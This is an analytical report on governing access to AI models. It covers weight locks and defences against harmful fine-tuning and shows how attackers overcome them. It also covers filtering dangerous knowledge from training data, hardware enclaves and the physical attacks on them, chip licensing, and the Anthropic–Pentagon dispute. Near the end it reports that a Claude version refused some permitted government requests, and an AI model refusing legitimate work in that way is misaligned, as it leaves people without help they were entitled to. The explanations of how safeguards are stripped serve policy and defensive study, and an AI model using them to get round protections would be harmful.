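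Larger models might also leak in ways that these small ones did not. The researchers offer no proof of security, and they say an attacker with a lot of computing power might search for the key systematically or study the model's internal activity. Any such method would work on every copy people have already downloaded, so the lock on a dangerous skill might have to hold for many years.

### Defences against harmful fine-tuning

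Other researchers have tried to change a model so that harmful fine-tuning fails, takes too long or ruins the model. Many of these defences leave the dangerous ability in the model and aim to stop an attacker from training away its refusals.

TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early attempt. It simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during the model's training, then adjusted the weights so that the simulated attack made less progress. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team had already overturned some of TAR's conclusions by changing details such as the random seed or the attacker's data.

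*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) retested a published TAR model, scoring its answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help. The most damaging attack produced a score 0.12 lower than on the same model without TAR. But TAR had already reduced the model's score on a general-knowledge test from about 45 to 18 per cent, so some of the apparent protection may have come from the model being worse at answering questions.

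The full benchmark covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which included a published defence. The researchers attacked each model in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each attack. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its general-knowledge score, because a badly damaged model isn't much use to an attacker, even if it agrees to every request.

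Every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. Even fine-tuning on harmless material made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, so an honest user could weaken a safeguard by accident. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a large loss of ability. Some did much better when the attacker could take only 64 training steps and only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. Tuning a defence called Booster against this weaker attack lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. The tuned defences still let the score reach at least 0.82 under full-strength fine-tuning. Such defences may be useful to a vendor that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, because it can limit the number of steps and screen the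 data, but it can't enforce either limit once it has published the weights.

Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning a defended model. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each combination at three learning rates, which set how far each step changes the weights. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama 3.1 at the highest rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model reached 0.528.

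They also reviewed 15 recent defences and found a common weakness. The developer has to design the defence around an assumed attack, such as a short training run or a limited change to the weights, and can't alter it after release. The attacker can then train for longer than the developer assumed.

Some of these defences allow harmful learning but are meant to make it destroy the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. With one of them, harmfulness on a model called Zephyr rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while the model's general score fell only from 57 to 50 per cent, a loss an attacker might gladly accept.

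The best result also came on Zephyr, where a defence called VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But VAA had already reduced the model's general score from 66 to 43 per cent, and it did much worse on the other models. Each run used a single random seed and stopped after three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, so it is unclear whether VAA would have held for longer.

### Making all fine-tuning expensive

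A defence that tries to recognise harmful training can fail if the attacker disguises or changes the data. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) avoids this problem by making all fine-tuning take more memory or computation. The method exploits the fact that a model can discard most of its intermediate results while producing an answer, whereas training has to store or recompute them because it works backwards through the network to decide how to adjust the weights.

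The researchers replaced a large block in each layer of the model with a chain of more than 140 thin layers. The chain does roughly the same calculation with about the same number of weights, but it produces many more intermediate results. It also makes fine-tuning less stable, since settings that suit the original model may not suit the chain.

They measure the strength of such a lock by a factor $\kappa$:

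$$\frac{\text{cost of the cheapest attack on the locked model}}{\text{cost of the cheapest attack on the original}} \geq \kappa$$

Both attacks have to reach the same performance on the same task. A true lock has to satisfy this for every task, but an experiment can only try some tasks, and it can miss an easier attack.

In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, the locked version never matched the original's best result. To reach its own best result, it needed 4.8 times as much training text as the original needed to reach the same level. It also used a third more computation per piece of text, so it needed at least 6.4 times as much computation in total.

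The lock also had drawbacks for honest users. The model's general-knowledge score fell from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent, although training the replacement layers for longer might recover some of this. With the strongest lock on an 8-billion-weight model, processing a long prompt took 22 per cent longer, and processing a batch of shorter ones took more than twice as long. A hospital that wanted to adapt the model to its own patient notes would also have to pay the higher training cost.

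A sixfold increase might deter a hobbyist with one graphics card, but fine-tuning a small model is cheap enough that a well-funded group would hardly notice. Somebody could also convert the locked layers back into ordinary ones, which Sakamoto and colleagues estimate costs about as much as applying the lock did. If one group did this and published the result, everybody else could fine-tune the model cheaply.

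This lock has no small secret that a vendor could issue to approved users. The vendor still has the original weights and could send them to a customer who needed to fine-tune the model. The customer would then have a complete unlocked copy, which could leak.

### A theorem about slowing fine-tuning

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines how secure a lock can be if it works by slowing convergence, training's approach to a good result. Training reduces a model's error in small steps. Where the error curves sharply as the weights change, large steps overshoot, so training needs smaller steps and more of them.

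If $L$ bounds this curvature, a standard result for well-behaved problems gives the number of steps $t$ that is enough to bring the error within $\epsilon$ of its minimum:

$$t \geq \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

Making $L$ a million times larger multiplies the number of steps required to move the weights from their starting point $\theta_0$ toward the minimum $\theta_*$ by about a thousand. In practice, the steps may have to become so small that they no longer usefully change the weights.

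A developer can increase the curvature by changing the model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that transform the signal in each layer. A matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input. The researchers' defence, SpecDef, greatly increases this value in a few layers and cancels the effect elsewhere, so the model gives almost the same answers as before.

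SpecDef did well against attackers who did not account for how it worked. With the chosen values increased 10,000-fold in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, ordinary attempts to restore its biology knowledge broke the model at every learning rate tested. Ten earlier defences, including TAR, each failed at one or more of those rates. Scores on standard tests changed by no more than about one percentage point, even with far larger multipliers.

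The researchers then proved two theorems about the limits of this approach. The first states that, under certain assumptions, a developer can raise the curvature without limit and keep the model's answers the same only by changing its weight matrices. The second gives the cost of undoing such a change. Suppose a network has $n$ layers, and $M$ is the largest singular value of any of its weight matrices. An attacker can then achieve

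$$\max_i \sigma_1(\theta_i) \leq M^{1/k}$$

at the cost of at most $(k-1)n$ extra layers, where $\sigma_1(\theta_i)$ is the largest singular value in layer $i$. If $M$ is a million, a network three times as deep can reduce it to 100, and one six times as deep can reduce it to 10.

This favours the attacker as the lock gets stronger. To double the size of the model the attacker needs, the developer has to square $M$. In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times as large, and undoing a multiplier of 10 million required one about ten times as large.

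The proof assumes that the inputs have a limited size and that the operations between the weight matrices don't greatly amplify changes. It applies directly to simple networks whose layers run in sequence, and it extends to common designs, including those used for language models, under further technical conditions. The attacker also needs to understand the defence and have the resources for the larger model.

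The second theorem shows how much enlargement is enough, so an attack that needs less could still exist, though the researchers think this unlikely. The theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of lock, such as a secret arrangement of the weights, encrypted weights or a model that never learned the dangerous material. It also doesn't address the memory and computation that Apple's method adds to each step, which is partly how that method works. Rosati and colleagues recommend looking at hardware and encryption for stronger guarantees.

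SpecDef could still prevent accidents, such as a company removing a model's refusals while training it on customer-service records. But it currently does this by blocking useful training too, which is one of the main reasons to download a model's weights.

On the evidence so far, a vendor shouldn't rely on any lock in published weights to stop a capable group from restoring a general skill through fine-tuning. The defences that slow training can deter people with little money or expertise. Tiered Language Models might protect isolated facts better, but nobody has yet shown that they protect a dangerous skill in a large model.

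### Leaving the knowledge out

A hidden capability is still in the model's weights, so someone who finds the key gets all of it. If the developer never trained the model on the subject, an attacker has to obtain suitable material and train the model on it, which may take expertise the attacker was hoping to get from the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They flagged training documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter filter removed all of the flagged documents, about 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. The other filter used a classifier on the last part of the training data to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

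The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

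Rosati and colleagues got a less encouraging result from one of the same filtered models. At the highest learning rate they tried, the model passed 60 per cent on a biology test after about 126 training steps. At a lower rate, it reached only 48 per cent after 510 steps. An unfiltered Llama model passed 60 per cent within 20 steps at either rate.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the knowledge, after finding that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original set. Even on Rosati and colleagues' figures, the filtered model needed many times more training than the unfiltered one, though filtering didn't make the knowledge impossible to restore.

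An attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Combining the filter with circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can easily find the relevant documents may not gain much from having a model read them. That argument is weaker for a capable model, which might combine many documents into a plan that the user couldn't have made alone.

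### Moonshot's attempt with hacking skills

Hacking is harder to filter out than a specialised branch of biology because it relies on programming skills that customers want, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding bugs and testing programs.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

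The timing of the filtering may also have limited its effect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, with the same base. If Moonshot filtered only the later training, any cyberattack material that K3 had already learned from would still have influenced the new model. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began.

The size of Moonshot's new Kimi model gives some protection, because fine-tuning it takes far more computing power than most criminals have. Moonshot puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A government or a large company could still fine-tune it and share the result.

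### Giving approved users the missing ability

Moonshot's filtering reduced the hacking ability available to both attackers and defenders. A security team that wants the version that scored 90.5 per cent can't request a key to unlock it, because the published file doesn't contain that version, so the team needs another model.

A vendor could train a second model on the removed material and offer it to approved users on its own servers. This costs more than issuing a key, but the vendor can check each user and revoke access at any time. The vendor could also send the second model to a few trusted organisations, but then it couldn't revoke their access, and a single leak would make the model public.

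O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option for hosted models, which relies on the filtered models' ability to use information in the prompt. The vendor would keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for a trusted user. This would suit a vaccine researcher who needs specific facts about a virus. It would probably help a penetration tester less, because much of that work depends on skill at finding and exploiting flaws, which the model can't look up.

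## Keys held in hardware

A vendor can let customers run a model on their own premises without giving them readable weights. The vendor sends the weights encrypted, and only a protected part of the customer's machine can decrypt them. The customer can run the model but can't fine-tune it or pass on a usable copy. This gives the vendor far more control than any lock built into published weights, provided the processor's owner can't extract the key or the decrypted weights.

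### Running weights the customer can't read

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or a network, but a processor needs the decrypted weights to produce an answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that calculating directly on encrypted numbers is not yet practical for large models. Confidential computing instead decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read.

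Before releasing the decryption key, the vendor needs evidence that it is dealing with a real TEE running the right software, which remote attestation provides. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of it and signs the result. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), an Nvidia GPU signs with a key that it creates at start-up and certifies with an identity key embedded in the device. The vendor can check those signatures without relying on anything the customer says.

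The security company that sold a hospital a malware-analysis box could use this system if the box had a network connection. The steps, based on Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, would be:

1. The company builds and signs the software that runs the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy listing the software and hardware it will accept.
2. The hospital starts the software in a TEE on an approved server.
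3. A verifier sends a random number that it uses only once. The processor and GPU include the number in their signed reports, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The verifier compares the reports with the policy. It rejects altered software, unexpected firmware and disabled security features.
5. If everything matches, a key-release service sends the decryption key to the TEE over a secure channel.
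6. The TEE decrypts the weights and the model starts answering requests.

The company can put its licence check and safety classifiers inside the approved software. If the hospital deletes one of them, the fingerprint changes and the service withholds the key. Hardware can therefore fix the main weakness of locks on a customer's own machine, which is that the customer can remove the check. It doesn't stop someone from borrowing an analyst's login, jailbreaking the model or training another model on its answers.

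The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7 per cent and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

### Who has to be trusted

Several parties can still defeat the arrangement, as Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* and Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain:

| Party | What the others trust it to do |
|---|---|
| Model vendor | Write software that doesn't copy the customer's data |
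| Operator of the server | Keep the machine running |
| Operator of the key-release service | Give the key only to approved software |
| Makers of the processor and GPU | Isolate the TEE properly and protect their signing keys |
| Supplier of the TEE software | Measure and report accurately what is running |

The key-release service is an obvious target for attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit its policy can in effect decrypt the model. They also say the assurance fails if another party controls the service and only software rules restrain it. Nvidia's design puts the service on the customer's premises, which suits a site with no outside connection, but it then matters who administers the service. If the vendor runs the service, it keeps control of the key, but the customer needs a connection to the vendor.

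Attestation also shows only that the software is the approved version, which may have flaws. If the vendor finds a flaw, it has to withdraw approval from that version, or an attacker could keep using the flaw to reach the weights.

### Attacks on protected processors

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors. With these keys they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, including in checks involving Nvidia GPUs. On AMD processors they recovered signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation keys. The attack required physical possession of a server, administrator control and less than $1,000 of equipment. Battering RAM, announced shortly before by KU Leuven and the University of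 Birmingham, also broke Intel and AMD protections. It required brief physical access to a server with an older type of memory.

Other attacks need no physical access. Researchers at the German institute CISPA announced one, StackWarp, in January 2026. It let someone who controlled the host software interfere with protected programs on AMD processors. AMD issued a fix, but a maker can't always correct a physical weakness in machines it has already sold.

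Processor makers generally don't claim that their TEEs can withstand physical attacks, and Nvidia explicitly excludes such attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud company whose guards keep strangers away from its servers, but much less reassuring when the vendor is worried about the customer, who can take a server apart in private.

*CloakLM* (2026) explains that Nvidia's protected GPUs control which software can read their main memory but don't encrypt its contents, including the model weights, because encryption would slow every calculation too much.

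An attacker needs to extract the weights only once, and can then publish them. The customer also keeps the encrypted file after the vendor cuts off the key, so a flaw discovered years later could still expose an old model.

### What companies sell and what they have demonstrated

Some leading models are already available on customers' premises. Google has made Gemini generally available for on-premises use, even at sites with no outside connection, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service supports confidential computing on processors and GPUs. In May 2026 Nvidia announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers and said that SpaceXAI would also offer models this way, with Nvidia's technology protecting the weights. The security company Fortanix sells a commercially supported version of Nvidia's key-release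 design, according to Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*.

Claude first became available on customers' premises on 2 December 2026, through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available too. The customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and runs the equipment. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes hardware isolation that prevents AWS and Anthropic from seeing the customer's data. According to *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* ("AWS makes Anthropic Claude available on premises for the first time") (Сизов, 2026), Amazon says this hardware, Nitro v7, is one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement.

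These accounts cover protecting the customer's data in much more detail than protecting the weights from the customer. AWS's control of the machines presumably helps protect the weights. The privacy of customer data also prevents the vendor's staff from reviewing requests for misuse, so any screening would have to run automatically inside the customer's installation.

Revocation on a customer's hardware is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, OPAQUE published Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding which machines may decrypt a model. OPAQUE's platform chief said the standard "protects the model from the customer". Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the software must renew its permission at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it has to stop the model and erase the key. Disconnecting the machine therefore wouldn't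 preserve access for long, provided the customer can't alter the software's clock.

OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on real Nvidia, Intel and AMD hardware. But Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration uses simulated evidence and a placeholder key. The demonstration's 91 tests check the protocol's logic, not the security of any chip.

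Researchers have also tried the idea on personal devices, which rarely have a protected GPU. In the *Amulet* (2025) prototype, the device's TEE decrypts a downloaded model and then scrambles its weights so that an ordinary GPU can run the calculations without access to the originals.

### Licences for the chips themselves

A chip licence would control the computing power needed to train or run any large model, whereas encrypting the weights controls only one model. The chip would work at full performance only while it had a valid licence, which its owner would have to renew periodically.

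An offline licence is a signed file, like those that unlock features in commercial products, so the chip needs no permanent connection. James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, described a simple version in 2024. A regulator would issue licences for particular chips, and the firmware would disable a chip that had no unused licence. Petrie thought a maker could add this scheme to some existing chips through a firmware update, and that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. A physical attack could defeat the scheme, but repeating the attack reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive. The regulator couldn't revoke a licence early, as with other offline licences.

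Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious proposal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) wrote the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, for ARIA, a British research-funding agency. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and check whether the chip's work followed agreed rules. The rules might require a licence or limit the computation in a training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the parts into new chips or adding them to existing ones.

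*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends pursuing simpler measures at the same time, including offline licensing and a "fixed set". A fixed set would restrict high-speed connections to a chosen group of chips so that owners couldn't combine small purchases into a large training cluster. Signed licences and TEEs are established technology, but no maker of AI chips is known to require a regulator's licence for its chips to run.

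### The Chip Security Act

The main bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, is about finding smuggled chips and doesn't require chips to have licences. A bipartisan group introduced it in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require that, within a year of the bill becoming law, advanced chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that helps detect illegal diversion.

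That mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives the options as site inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip. To check location by signal, a trusted server can time the chip's reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request can't have come from more than about 1,500 km away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without the chip's signing key. This is a better test of location than the GPS reading that DJI's drones relied on, though it gives only a rough area.

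Some supporters of tracking want a stricter bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't say they should be unannounced, so an owner might have time to move the evidence. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment, so the only evidence is Foster's recollection.

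Congressional leaders were planning to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed and that they expected to publish the text within days. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills under consideration in November, had not become law as of 5 December, and the final wording could still differ from the committee's version.

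### Nvidia's objection and the replies

Nvidia set out its case in August 2025, when it was under pressure from both the United States and China. Some American legislators wanted controls in its chips, and China's internet regulator had summoned the company to ask whether its H20 chips already contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. A Chinese customer that believed they did would have good reason to buy from someone else.

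Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in control is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Nvidia's GPUs are in MRI machines and air-traffic systems, so an attack could do damage well beyond AI. The post cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that let the government recover users' keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its backdoor undermined public confidence. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and rejects the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature.

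The argument is strongest against a secret remote switch. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that reporting a chip's location doesn't disable the chip. That reply would be weaker if tracking led to further controls, and Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted that the original bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

Advocates of licensing reply that buyers would know about an offline licence, and that the chip wouldn't need to accept outside commands, so a hacker couldn't use them to switch it off remotely. The proposals also concern powerful AI chips in data centres, not most of the equipment on Nvidia's list. FlexHEG's designers want outsiders to be able to audit the supervising processor, so that owners needn't take the maker's word for what it does.

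These answers don't remove the single point of failure. If the licensing authority stopped issuing licences, through a fault or a political decision, every chip that depended on it would eventually slow down or stop. If somebody stole its signing key, smugglers could make their own licences. Nvidia's mining limiter failed partly because the company released the wrong driver, which suggests that a chip maker can lose control of a lock without anyone attacking the chip.

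### Power over the hardware

Encrypted weights suit a vendor with a new model and a few customers who can't use the cloud. The vendor can offer its most capable model while making copying and fine-tuning much harder. But the method doesn't help with weights that people have already downloaded, because they have no reason to move those weights into a TEE. Chip licensing could still make those models harder to fine-tune or run at scale, but only on chips that have the lock, and millions of AI chips are already in use without it.

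Both approaches give chip makers more power. A vendor that relies on attestation accepts a machine because Intel, AMD or Nvidia has certified its parts. If a maker revokes a chip's certificate, the verifier will not release a key to that chip, even if the vendor and the customer both want the model to run. A chip licence would extend that power to every program on the chip.

A government with authority over the maker could order it to use this power, much as the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. That order affected one company's products, but an order to a dominant chip maker could affect many AI vendors at once, along with hospitals and laboratories that have never used a restricted model. Foreign buyers of the F-35 already worry about this kind of dependence, and a required licence would add a way to block use.

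## Who should hold override authority

The vendor, a government, the customer or an independent trustee could hold the power to open or close a gate on an AI model, or several of them could share it so that none could act alone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power to close the gates on two models against Anthropic's wishes. A longer dispute, still in the courts, began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

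### Five possible holders

| Holder | Speed | Legitimacy | Accountability | Coercion and theft | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | Minutes on its own servers | Weak for risks to outsiders | Customers, owners, some lawsuits | One company to rob or order | Good, if the vendor agrees |
| Government | Hours by order, weeks by licence | Strong if a law authorises it | Courts, legislature, elections | One agency to rob, and few can resist it | Depends on the officials on duty |
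| Customer | Immediate | Good for its own affairs only | Liability after the harm | Many keys, often badly guarded | Best |
| Independent trustee | Days, unless staff are on call | Depends on who appoints it | Its written duties | Small, so easy to pressure | Poor without a night desk |
| Several must agree | As slow as the last approval needed | Can be broad | Members can blame one another | Strong if they are independent | Poor if all must agree |

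A hospital facing a cyberattack at three in the morning would prefer to hold the unlock key itself. But a mistake with some capabilities would mostly hurt other people. For example, people infected with an engineered virus would not have agreed to let a laboratory manage its own access.

Trustees already exist in the software business. A customer who depends on a small supplier can pay an escrow agent to keep a copy of the source code and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt. This works because bankruptcy is easy to verify. But deciding whether an unknown firm should get help with exploit development takes judgement and technical staff. A trustee that hired those staff from the vendor might decide much as the vendor would.

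### Permissive action links

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. At some European bases, allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs attached and only one American sentry on guard. Members of Congress who toured the bases worried that an ally or a mutinous unit could take the weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons assigned to NATO.

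A permissive action link is a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions lock up after several wrong attempts. The designers put the switch deep inside so that tearing it out would ruin parts the weapon needs. Soldiers could therefore hold the weapon without permission to use it, because the code would arrive only with the order.

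Weapons designers call this difficulty "always/never", meaning that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorised use, but it can also block an authorised launch, for instance if an enemy strike kills everyone who has the codes. For decades the US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles because a submerged crew might be unable to receive a code. It required several officers to act together instead. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that it wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the people who had to use the lock made it useless because they feared a failed launch more than an unauthorised one.

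An army can count and guard its nuclear weapons, so the lock only has to delay a thief until help arrives, but someone who copies a model's weights can spend years trying to break the lock. The balance between "always" (working whenever authorised users need it) and "never" (never working without authorisation) is also less settled for AI. One unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war, which justifies giving much more weight to "never". With malware analysis, refusing a defender during an attack may do more harm than helping a mediocre criminal.

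### The Clipper chip and "Keys Under Doormats"

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that encrypted telephones use the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own key. Under an arrangement cryptographers call key escrow, the government would split a copy of that key into two parts and give one to NIST and the other to an office of the Treasury. Neither part was any use alone, but police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both and decrypt the calls.

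In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, showed that users could use the chip's encryption without giving the police the information they needed to find the right key. Few people bought the phones, and the administration dropped the plan within a few years.

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by 15 computer scientists and security experts, responded to officials' renewed calls for access to encrypted messages. It raised three technical objections to such "exceptional access". Companies would have to keep keys that they should normally delete after use. Their systems would become more complicated and so have more flaws. The means of access would be concentrated in a few places, and anyone who broke into one of them could read everyone's messages. The paper also raised the question of which governments would get access, since a company that gave it to the US government could hardly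 refuse the Chinese government on principle.

Good evidence supports the third objection. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, Chinese hackers reached systems that American telephone companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

The argument applies directly to any plan that gives a government or a trustee its own copy of a vendor's master key, or its own switch on the vendor's servers, because each one is another thing to steal. It applies much less to a legal order telling the vendor to use a gate it already runs. Such an order can still be wrong or illegal, but it doesn't create a new key that someone could steal.

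### What Anthropic's contract forbade

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the Pentagon dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

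Anthropic couldn't technically enforce those two limits or see what the Pentagon did with the model, so it relied on the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address. A vendor is well placed to make the engineering judgement about reliability, but the argument about surveillance is mostly an opinion about what the law ought to be.

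Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court saw an offer of flexibility and no sign that Anthropic wanted any control beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would have good reason not to depend on reaching a supplier during an operation.

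Things got worse after a second incident, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

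### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, and that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

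The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 covers the military's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 uses a broader definition of risk. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael was still exchanging draft contract terms with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

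Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do so on 8 April. In explaining its decision, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

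### What Anthropic can change after deployment

Michael warned in his risk memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no access to the deployed model and no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

Anthropic's head of public-sector work told the California court what control the company has once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic can't reach the model, change it, shut it down or read the prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring component that scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The model doesn't change by itself, so Anthropic has to train a new one to change Claude's behaviour. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test the new model before anyone uses it in operations.

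The government offered no evidence against this. By August it had backed away from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. If Anthropic had disappeared, the Pentagon's copy would presumably have kept working as long as someone kept the computers running, so by that test the installed model had no vendor-held gate.

Anthropic influences the next version of Claude, because training affects what a model will refuse. The government's lawyers fell back on this point, arguing that the company could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a future model. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude had openly refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

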